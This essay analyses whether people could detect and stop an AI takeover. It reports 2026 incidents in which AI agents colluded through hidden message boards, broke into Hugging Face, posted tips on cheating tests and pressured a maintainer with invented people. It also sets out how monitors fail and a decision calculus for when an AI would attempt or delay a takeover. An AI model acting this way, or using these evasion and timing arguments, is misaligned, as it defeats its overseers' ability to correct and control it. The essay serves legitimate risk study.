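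Grimes concedes that using exposed secrets may make his leak rate too high, but reasonably replies that his other choices lower it. For example, he counted the entire staff of the NSA as knowing about PRISM. If only 1,000 of them did, the leak rate would be 30 times higher. Nobody knows how large either error is, so the errors could cancel out or leave the estimate ten times too high or too low.

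### Hidden data centres

An AI would need computers elsewhere to operate beyond its developer's reach, and large numbers of AI processors are hard to hide. Each processor uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and supporting equipment. The 200,000 processors that the AI Sable uses for its overnight run in Yudkowsky and Soares's story would draw about 280 megawatts, roughly as much as 230,000 American homes. Sites of that size need large electrical connections and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI already tracks many of the largest AI data centres using satellite images and building permits, although their owners are not trying to hide them.

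Sable's secret copy runs on 2,000 processors, which would draw about 2.8 megawatts, as much as an ordinary factory or a large hospital might use. An inspector looking for unusual power use would find a much larger data centre far more easily than this one. The difficulty of hiding a data centre therefore limits how much thinking an AI can do in secret, but does not prevent it altogether.

Grimes's model gives a rough estimate of how likely insiders are to expose a secret. If 1,000 workers know what a hidden data centre is for, the chance that at least one of them exposes it within three years is about 1 percent at his lowest leak rate and 48 percent at his highest. This range is too wide to be of much use, and workers who believed they were serving an ordinary customer would not know there was anything to expose.

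Several weak sources of evidence can add up to a good chance of discovery. Suppose that satellite images, electricity records, chip sales and insiders each have an independent 10 percent chance per year of revealing a site. The chance that at least one reveals it is 34 percent in one year and 72 percent over three years. These numbers are illustrative, and recognising a hostile AI would be harder than finding the site. A data centre running one looks the same from the outside as one that serves customers, so inspectors would also need to know what its computers were doing.

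An AI might not need its own site. In the incidents that became public in 2026, AI agents misbehaved on computers that their developers or testers had provided.

### What people noticed in 2026

OpenAI's agents gave the clearest test of whether people notice AI systems working together without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Agents that were supposed to work separately used an internal software service as a message board. They also found a way onto the internet, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

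OpenAI's staff saw signs of this long before the break-in. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents overloaded the software service until it stopped working. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, but the agents had built another by 8 July.

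The security leaders who handled the outage did not know what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI had most of the evidence it needed about six weeks before the break-in, but nobody had put it together.

The agents stole credentials from Hugging Face and ran their own code on dozens of its servers, mostly between 11 and 13 July. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and had already worked out that an autonomous AI system was responsible. Hugging Face did not say whose system it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the break-in the next day. It made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of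 the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

Even then, investigators first thought that only one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR later found that about 700 had done so over six days, and that some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

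The second incident overlapped with the first. For about two months starting in May, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German website for programmers, as another message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips on cheating in tests. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reports that the site's moderator began deleting pages in June and the agents responded by making backups. Two outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised AI activity.

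These agents were barely disguised, and about half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people apparently connected to OpenAI, which suggests that the company found out before the public did. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, so detection by a developer does not guarantee that anyone else will hear about it.

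People discovered the third incident much faster. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI agents could solve a hacking challenge. The agents had internet access, and some safety filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour.

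| Incident | How long it went unnoticed | Who noticed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | About 2 weeks until the first signs, 10 weeks until OpenAI understood | An OpenAI team, Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security monitoring | Intruders on 41 Hugging Face servers, stolen credentials, four private code repositories copied |
| OpenAI's agents on DseWiki | About a month until the moderator acted, over 3 months until outsiders identified the agents | The moderator, apparently OpenAI, then independent researchers | A website full of unwanted pages |
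| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Up to 3 days | The software maintainer, then AISI's security team | None found |

Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its released software, though the agents had reached five customer datasets. AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

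In all three incidents, somebody noticed something odd fairly quickly, but in the two OpenAI cases it took much longer to work out what it meant. The incidents moderately support the argument that large-scale action is hard to hide, because a real takeover attempt would have to last longer and involve far more activity. However, the agents were trying to pass tests, and few of them put much effort into staying hidden.

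### Recognising hostile intent

Investigators have read much of the agents' written reasoning but still disagree about what the agents intended. An expert interviewed by Scientific American thought that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in was not malicious and only did what its training had optimised it to do. OpenAI likewise blames the agents' determination to solve test problems, some of them possibly unsolvable. The agents kept attacking Hugging Face to raise their score, even though the extra work could not have raised it.

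That explanation is probably right, but it would also be a natural first guess if an AI were preparing a takeover. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the whole group. One recognised that its next step was outside its task and paused, but another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. An AI seeking power would want the same access and credentials as one seeking test answers, so investigators might not be able to tell them apart until later.

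Asking an AI about its intentions does not reliably show what it will do either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created AISI's test in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks the situation is simulated.

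People can sometimes act against an AI before they understand its intentions. AISI stopped its tests within an hour, long before anyone had studied why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. But stopping a few test runs causes little disruption. Officials would want to be much surer that an AI was hostile if stopping it meant closing services that millions of people relied on.

### How much the 2026 incidents say about detection

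The three incidents give a crude estimate of the detection rate in the timing model. OpenAI understood the first after 2.3 months, outsiders identified the agents in the second after about 3.5 months, and AISI discovered the third after 0.1 months. The average is about two months, or a detection rate of 0.5 per month. At that rate, and with a response lag of three months, an AI would have about 3 chances in 100,000 of avoiding timely detection if its plan took 24 months, and a 22 percent chance if its plan took six months.

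This estimate includes only incidents that people discovered. Suppose three others have each been running for ten months without anyone noticing. There would then be three discoveries in about 36 months of total activity, and the discovery rate would fall from 0.5 to about 0.08 per month. The chance of hiding a 24-month plan for long enough would rise from near zero to 17 percent.

Some evidence suggests that other cases exist. Within days of the DseWiki report, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 more sites that OpenAI's agents had used between May and July. Nolan reports that the outside review of the Hugging Face incident covered only about a week of activity and left out a later break-in at OpenAI itself.

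Developers can reduce this uncertainty by searching complete records instead of waiting for an alarm. Anthropic did this after four incidents in which a setup error had connected Claude to the internet during tests that were supposed to be simulations. A first scan of its transcripts picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is better evidence than the lack of an alarm, but it covers only activity that Anthropic recorded, and it depends on one AI model recognising misbehaviour by another from the same company.

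The AI systems in these incidents were also not capable of a takeover. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that present systems cannot cause a loss of human control, and notes that AI would first have to get much better at hiding its actions, among other things. METR came to a similar view in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment had been low in July. METR thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

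If we catch today's models mainly because their abilities are limited, that is weak evidence that we could catch stronger ones. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with AI's abilities.

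Tests before release are also hard to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave worse when it doesn't. If so, only the runs in which it suspects nothing show how it would behave in ordinary use.

Suppose that a model suspects a test in 95 percent of runs and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 2 percent of the rest. In 1,000 tests, it would suspect nothing in about 50, and there would be a 36 percent chance that it behaved well in all of them. If it never suspected a test, testers would almost certainly see it misbehave at least once in 1,000 runs. A spotless record would therefore give testers good grounds for confidence only if the model had not suspected the tests.

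### When AI does most of the ordinary work

Detection may become harder even if AIs get no better at hiding. The researchers who found the DseWiki edits recognised AI agents partly by their superhuman speed and their focus on technical problems. Those signs helped on a quiet website in 2026, but they would be much less useful if millions of legitimate agents were writing software, ordering parts and running laboratories at the same speed.

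Suppose that ten hostile jobs are under way, and that a monitor catches 90 percent of hostile jobs and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless ones.

| Harmless jobs | Hostile jobs flagged | Harmless jobs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 10 million | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

The monitor is equally accurate in both rows, but in the second, investigators would have to check about 1,100 alarms for each real one, and they might reasonably begin to ignore alarms. OpenAI's staff saw an alarm on 27 June and let the test continue, at a time when AI agents were doing far less of the world's work than they might in ten years.

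More AI also means more help with checking alarms. If a second monitor, as accurate as the first, checked every flagged job in the bottom row, about 8 hostile jobs and 10 harmless ones would remain flagged, so almost half of the remaining alarms would again be real. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. A second copy of the same model might make the same mistakes as the first, or might deliberately let the hostile jobs through.

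The 2023 blog post *Stuxnet, not Skynet* describes an extreme version of that worry. In its scenario, AI runs a fully automated economy that people cannot understand without AI's help. A hostile AI controls the systems that human experts use to see what is going on, so people have plenty of information but none of it is reliable. The post compares this to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges while technicians' screens showed normal readings.

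By then, the hostile AI has secretly gained control of the leading AI systems at every major company or persuaded them to join it. People could have detected this earlier, when they still understood most of the economy and had instruments the AI did not control. A commenter on the post points out that the plan might also fail if some capable AIs remained on humanity's side. The scenario shows that detection could become nearly impossible after a successful infiltration, but it gives much less reason to think the infiltration itself would go unnoticed.

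Physical work is harder to hide than computer activity, because every factory needs land, power and materials, and people can visit it. But if robots routinely make more robots, a visitor who sees this happening learns little. The argument that large-scale action is hard to hide is therefore strongest for an attempt in the next few years, while large AI-run projects are still unusual enough to attract questions. It gets weaker as such projects become common, unless people have monitors that a hostile AI can neither influence nor predict.

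## Whether people would respond in time

People who notice a misbehaving AI do not always stop it. The UK AI Security Institute ended its tests within an hour, but OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alarm and let theirs continue.

Critics object that nobody has verified step 4 of the covert-action argument, the claim that people will respond to a hostile AI and succeed. In the timing model, early detection achieves little when the response is unreliable.

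### Four parts of a response

1. The people in charge agree that the AI is a threat.
2. They decide to act, despite the cost.
3. They have the means to act, such as legal powers, technical staff and a list of the computers to switch off.
4. Their action works against an opponent that adapts to it.

People who detect a hostile AI may still have to persuade others to act, because they may not have the power to stop it themselves. An engineer might be certain of the danger and still fail to convince a chief executive or a minister.

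Success at one part of the response is poor evidence of success at the next, because each requires different abilities. A government might agree on the threat within a day but have no legal power to close a data centre, while another might have every power it needs but not know where all the AI's copies are.

The chance of stopping an AI also depends on when officials agree to act. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that they agree early, while the AI is weak and they have an 80 percent chance of stopping it. There is a 50 percent chance that they agree six months later, when the evidence is unmistakable but the chance of stopping the AI has fallen to 30 percent. In the remaining 10 percent of cases they never agree. The response then succeeds 47 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.47). Multiplying the 90 percent chance that officials ever agree by the 80 percent chance that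 early action works would give 72 percent, which is too high because most of the agreement comes too late for early action.

### Sleepwalk bias

People who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) calls this sleepwalk bias, because the forecaster assumes everyone else will sleepwalk into the catastrophe. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a bloody revolution. Before the year 2000, many people expected a date bug to cripple the world's computers, but programmers fixed it.

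Schubert suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. The second is that people confuse predictions with warnings. A warning that disaster will follow if nobody acts is not very alarming, since somebody always acts, so people who want to be heard may simply predict the disaster. If that prediction frightens others into preventing the disaster, it turns out to be wrong. A p(doom) of 50 percent could be too high for either reason.

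He treats this as one consideration among many. People who study existential risk have thought about the bias a lot and may have corrected for it, or overcorrected. He also warns that optimistic predictions can prove false because people believe them, as this one would if everyone were so sure of a strong response that nobody prepared one.

Readers of the post replied with disasters in which people failed to respond adequately despite having time. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. The *Titanic* took over two and a half hours to sink, and the crew still launched lifeboats with empty seats. Schubert answered that he had never denied such cases and claimed only that people overestimate how often they happen. Checking that claim would require a representative sample of past warnings and their outcomes, which nobody in the discussion had. The outcomes would also be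 hard to classify, because a disaster that people worked to avert can look the same as one that was never going to happen.

Schubert's list of when to expect sleepwalking, which he added after the discussion, is more useful. The last column of the table applies that list to a hostile AI.

| Sleepwalking is more likely if | Schubert's examples | A takeover attempt by an AI |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe arrives too fast | None | Possible if it needs only months |
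| People cannot tell whether it is coming | The financial crisis, possibly AGI | Likely if the AI hides |
| Other concerns seem more pressing | Climate change | Less likely after the incidents of 2026 |
| Conflict or free-riding gets in the way | The First World War, climate change | Likely, since companies and countries compete |
| The problem is technically harder than people thought | None | Unknown, because nobody has had to remove a capable AI that resists |

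Sleepwalk bias is a good reason to expect people to take a visible danger seriously and want to act, but a much weaker reason to expect them to succeed. The programmers who fixed the date bug knew the deadline years ahead and had no opponent working against them.

### One forecaster's change of mind

The blogger Liam Robins became more hopeful about how people would respond to a hostile AI over a year in which his p(doom) rose about sixfold. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), Robins considered 11 reasons to doubt that AI will bring doom, collected by the debate host Liron Shapira, and gave nearly all of them a probability. He gave 20 percent to one that he rephrased as the claim that if a misaligned AGI emerges, humans will identify it and stop it from taking over. Companies were already rushing safety tests, and rivalry between America and China could make both countries careless.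 But he thought that developers do not want to die and would put their best engineers on the problem as soon as they saw a serious threat.

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) raised the score to 30 percent. Safety researchers had long feared that AI would jump from harmless to lethal, leaving no time to learn from smaller failures. Robins now thinks the danger will probably grow gradually. Warning shots have come first, and AI companies and officials have paid attention to them. He still expects developers to fail against a rogue superintelligence.

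His total rose mainly because he stopped discounting it so heavily. In June 2025 his answers implied a p(doom) of about 31 percent. He then multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because developers and officials seemed calm, which left 2.76 percent. Within two weeks he had revised the post, and Shapira's show notes list it under its new title with a figure of 3.38 percent.

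By August 2026 his answers implied 42.22 percent. He had become surer that AGI is coming soon, and more doubtful that intelligence makes an AI morally good, which outweighed his new hope about the response. He had also dropped two of the three discounts. He no longer trusted developers and officials to act on a danger they could see, and he had decided that humanity's survival so far proves little, since nobody would be around to discuss the alternative. He kept only the superforecasters, giving 60 percent weight to their median of 0.88 percent for a catastrophe by 2050:

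0.4 × 42.22 + 0.6 × 0.88 ≈ 17.42

With the old discounts, his new answers would have given 3.8 percent, so nearly all of the increase comes from the change in how much he defers to other people.

The 30 percent score covers detection and response together. If Robins thought people had an even chance of identifying the AI in time, he would have to give the response a 60 percent chance of working once they had. He goes too far when he says the past year has disproved the fear of a sudden jump. The incidents show that weak AIs can misbehave visibly before strong ones exist, but a later system could still improve too fast for people to keep up. He mostly reports a surge of interest, which he admits may not fix anything. That surge is evidence about whether people would agree and be willing to act, but the rest of the response remains untested.

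### What Britain did in early 2020

COVID-19 was a visible danger that experts had described in advance. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since examined how the United Kingdom's four governments responded, and most of the dates below come from its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. The January date is from the Institute for Government's *UK government coronavirus decision making*, and the February details are from The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*.

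| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 January | COBR, the government's emergency committee, first met about the virus |
| February | The prime minister chaired no COBR meeting, and the Cabinet did not meet during the half-term break |
| 13 March | It was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated |
| 16 March | The government advised people to isolate and keep their distance |
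| 23 March | The government ordered a lockdown |
| Late September to early October | The government chose weak restrictions for England over a short lockdown |
| 5 November | England's second national lockdown began |

The UK took 59 days to go from its first emergency meeting on Covid-19 to a lockdown. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, her statement as chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett calls February "a lost month". All four UK governments knew that the virus would infect up to 80 percent of the population in a reasonable worst case, but none had planned for a lockdown. By the time ministers first considered one, it was too late to avoid it, according to the inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025).

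Part of the reason was a widespread belief that the country was well prepared, which health officials encouraged with misleading assurances. The covert-action argument could do similar harm if it makes officials so sure they could always stop a hostile AI that they see less reason to check.

Hallett cites modelling which suggests that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000. The exact figure needs some caution, because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports* page records that the head of Britain's statistics regulator wrote to the inquiry in February 2026 about how it had presented the modelling. But a week would still have mattered, because infections were growing exponentially. A week's delay would matter much less than it did with the virus if an AI's robots doubled in number once a year, but it could matter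 more if the AI were copying itself from server to server.

The autumn is more troubling than the spring because ministers had already been through one wave. They had better data, more testing and plenty of warning, but they were late again. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and introduced a two-week lockdown on 23 October. Scotland did better by acting quickly on local outbreaks. In 2021 all four governments delayed reopening when the Delta variant appeared, which gave the vaccination programme more time. The governments learned from experience, but only after more than one damaging failure, and a successful AI takeover would not leave people free to try again.

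The first three parts of the response were delayed. Ministers were slow to accept the scale of the danger and slow to decide what to do, and the testing system could not cope. Lockdowns saved lives once they were imposed, and in December 2020 Britain became the first country to start vaccinating. But governments were still planning to relax the rules for Christmas when the more infectious Alpha variant spread from Kent. The variant surprised them even though it arose by mutation, without any plan.

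Britain's record suggests that people eventually respond to an obvious danger, but often weeks later than they should. That would be fast enough to stop an AI that needed years to reach the point of no return, but not one that was a month away from it when people detected it. People may respond faster to an AI than Britain's record suggests, because switching off some data centres would usually disrupt their lives far less than confining a whole country to its homes, unless the country depended on them.

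### Why a warning might not lead to action

Optimists like Robins expect warning shots to prepare people for something worse. Pessimists reply that people can explain each one away by saying that the AI was trying to pass a test or mistakenly believed its victims were simulated. Such explanations are often true, which makes them easy to accept when they are false. People can also mistake an incident that does little damage for proof that safeguards work.

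A developer's natural response to an incident is to stop that particular behaviour from happening again. This helps if the behaviour was the whole problem, but if it was a sign that the AI has hostile aims, the fix could remove the sign without changing the aims.

No safe experiment could settle the disagreement. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, take no position on whether the risk is real, but point out that nobody should test it directly unless they are already confident that AI won't cause extinction. Even indirect tests usually require building a powerful AI, which adds to any risk. They also doubt that theory can settle it, because a model detailed enough to represent the arguments for extinction may be too complicated to analyse rigorously. Officials who want conclusive evidence before they act may therefore never get it, or may get it only from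 the disaster itself.

Competition can prevent action even among people who agree about the danger. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, and a country that stops alone may fear losing to an enemy. Robins thinks some developers want to stop but feel unable to without central coordination. He cites a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior managers, asked the US government to help slow the whole industry. The statement is good evidence that many insiders accept the threat, but they asked for government help because they did not think their companies would stop on their own.

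Economic dependence makes the decision harder still. Suppose officials compare the cost of a shutdown with the expected harm of leaving the AI running, and the disaster they fear would cost $10 trillion. If a shutdown costs $100 billion, they should act once they think the disaster is 1 percent likely. If hospitals, banks and power companies rely on the AI so heavily that a shutdown costs $3 trillion, they should wait until they think it is 30 percent likely. Collecting the extra evidence takes time, and the AI can use that time.

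If the possible disaster is extinction, the calculation favours acting at either price, even if the probability is very small. But officials have to believe that extinction is a real possibility. People would also see the cost of a needless shutdown, but not the disaster that a justified one had prevented.

Unlike a virus, an AI could also join the debate about whether to switch it off. It might write reassuring analyses, discredit the people raising the alarm, or promise benefits to a government that keeps it running. Kovarik and colleagues list people, governments, companies and cultural pressures among the means a restricted AI could use to get around its restrictions. Claude Mythos 5 tried a crude version of this when it used invented people to pressure a software maintainer. The maintainer had only one piece of code to judge, a much simpler decision than a legislature would face.

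Warning shots could still help despite these arguments, which suggest that a warning is most likely to work if its cause is clear, the response requires little sacrifice, and rivals have to respond too. An incident that kills people and that everyone traces to a hostile AI would probably produce strong action, but an AI with any skill at planning would try not to cause one before it was ready.

### What governments did in 2026

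The US government showed in June 2026 that it can force a company to withdraw a leading AI model almost at once. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. That Friday, the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

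The government used export controls, which normally govern what companies may sell abroad. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so an order about foreigners led to a complete suspension. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of such powers in this way. The government was able to act, but officials had to improvise with a law written for another purpose.

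They improvised without much agreement about the threat. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, though it says government researchers tested its safeguards and also found them very strong. It adds that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such a discovery.

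Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, referred to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials had also asked OpenAI to offer its newest model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners.

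The withdrawal is encouraging because a government that took months to pass a law could still remove a product with hundreds of millions of users in an evening. But this was easy partly because Anthropic obeyed, though it disputed the reasons, and because customers could switch to its other models, which limited the economic cost. Anthropic also kept the withdrawn models and continued testing their safeguards. Cutting off customers is much easier than stopping a model from running anywhere, and it would not stop a copy that had already left the company.

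A quick response to a minor problem can also make later responses harder. If companies and the public come to see the June order as a mistake, officials may struggle to get agreement the next time, when the danger could be greater. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. Most of the measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would take 18 months to come into force. The proposals show that legislators are taking the threat more seriously, but they don't yet give the government any new means of stopping an AI.

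The White House had moved faster by asking for less. On 29 September, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A December report by Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, names six companies that agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could help people agree sooner that there is a threat. But the accord relies on companies keeping their word, which they would be least likely to do if they thought stopping would ruin them.

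No government has yet had to respond to an AI that resists. Fable 5 did nothing to stay online, and the accord and the bills have not been tested in any emergency.

### Removing an AI that copies itself

If an AI resisted, a response that worked once might not keep working. For example, an AI might have 1,000 copies on rented and stolen computers. Every week people might remove some of them, and each remaining copy might make one more.

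| Share removed each week | Copies after one week | What happens in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1,200 | The number keeps growing |
| 60% | 800 | Fewer than one left after about 31 weeks |
| 90% | 200 | Fewer than one left after about 5 weeks |

People make progress only if they remove more than half of the copies each week. Epidemics have a similar threshold, since an outbreak shrinks only when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. The table is based on the pessimistic assumption that the AI can always find more computers. A large model needs expensive processors, and the owners of those processors might notice that they were busy. The table also leaves out anything the AI might learn from its losses, which is optimistic because the copies that survive would tend to be the best hidden.

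In 2026, OpenAI's agents recovered from some of the actions people took against them by backing up deleted pages and rebuilding an erased message board. This took little skill because nobody had yet found and closed every route the agents were using.

Gruetzemacher (2026) finds extensive work on preventing a loss of control but very little on what to do once an AI is operating outside human control. He proposes dividing the work into response (containing the AI and neutralising the threat) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions so that a failure does less harm). Resilience would also make it easier to order a response such as a shutdown, because a shutdown would do less harm if hospitals could run without AI for a week.

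### What would count as verification

Governments have practised for AI emergencies mainly by talking through them. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes the first American exercise with the industry, a tabletop session in June 2024 about threats from hackers. Later sessions have involved larger crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, one of a series of scenarios that RAND designed to prepare the United States for crises caused by advanced AI. Participants acted as the senior members of America's National Security Council and recommended a response. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials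 playing Cabinet members.

These exercises can reveal who disagrees with whom, and which powers people wrongly think they have. After a simulation described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, one participant said that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. But participants in a tabletop exercise only have to say they would switch off a data centre, so they don't learn how long that takes or whether they could reach the person with the password.

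Written plans have the same limitation. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as dangers that call for monitoring and prevention. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting the files that contain AI models and building a stronger safety culture. Britain had also planned for a pandemic, but found in March 2020 that nobody had planned a lockdown.

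Testing whether people would respond in time would require timed live drills. The organisers would raise an unannounced alarm, then record how long people took to agree on the threat, give the order and stop the last copy of the AI. The drills would need to include cloud companies and foreign governments, because a hostile AI could use computers belonging to either. In a separate drill, hospitals, banks and power companies would work without their AI systems for a few days to show how much disruption a real shutdown might cause.

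No government or company appears to have published results from a drill like this on a leading AI system. The nearest substitutes are two unplanned shutdowns. The UK AI Security Institute stopped its own tests in less than an hour, and Anthropic suspended two models on the day it received the order. Both organizations controlled the systems and could reach the computers running them, so their times are closer to the fastest possible response than to a typical one.

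A few successful drills would not prove much. To be 95 percent confident that a response works at least 80 percent of the time, defenders would need 14 successes in a row, because a response that works exactly 80 percent of the time would pass all 14 drills only about 4 percent of the time (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044). The drills would also have to be realistic. An AI told to avoid shutdown on an isolated network, with the defenders unaware of where its copies were, would be a much better test than a model that simply goes offline. Losing to it would be strong evidence that the defenders were not ready. But it could not safely be as capable as the AI that people fear, so defenders who beat it would still not know how they would fare against a stronger one.

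## Waiting, acting in the open and being handed power

Emergency powers and shutdown drills help people stop an AI that has already started trying to take over. But an AI might wait until people are less able to stop it. People could also lose control through changes made in the open, or hand control over willingly.

### How an AI might weigh a takeover

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith asks when attempting a takeover would be a rational choice for an AI, a question his six-premise estimate did not examine in detail. The AI must be able to make and carry out plans, and it must care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. An AI whose only goal is to deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a plan that takes a month.

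For an AI that meets these conditions, Carlsmith lists five things that affect the choice:

- how much it values its best option that doesn't involve a takeover
- how much it values the result of a successful takeover
- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how bad it thinks a failed attempt would be

Leaving aside the objections to lying or killing, the comparison is simple. Let *S* be the value of success to the AI, *F* the value of failure, *B* the value of never trying, and *p* the chance of success. An attempt is worth *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F*, so the AI should try only if

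*p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

If success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and never trying 40, trying is the better choice only when the chance of success is above 40 percent. If failure is worth −100 instead, the chance must be above 70 percent.

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk depends heavily on the assumption that takeover would be very easy. If success is almost certain, even a trivial benefit justifies an attempt. He cites Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. A 1 percent chance that people would shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip would make this plan much less attractive. Under the formula, an AI already 99.9 percent sure of its paperclip would need a takeover plan more than 99.9 percent likely to succeed.

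An AI that expects people to detect and stop it may decide not to try, so the difficulty of hiding could protect people even if they never catch an AI.

### Waiting for a better chance

The same AI might only postpone its attempt. Suppose that success is worth 100 to it, and that failure is worth 0. An attempt now has a 30 percent chance of success, so it is worth 30. If the AI waits a year, its chance of success will rise to 50 percent, but there is a 20 percent chance that its developer will replace it with a newer model first, which is also worth 0 to it. Waiting is worth

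0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40

so the AI should wait. If never trying is worth 35, it has no reason to attempt a takeover today but a good reason to attempt one next year. Until then, it could behave exactly like an AI that would never try.

How long the AI should wait depends on how likely it is to be replaced. In the table, its chance of success is 30 percent if it acts now, 50 percent after one year, 60 percent after two and 65 percent after three.

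| Chance of replacement each year | Value of trying now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 48 | 54 | 56 |
| 20% | 30 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 15 | 8 |

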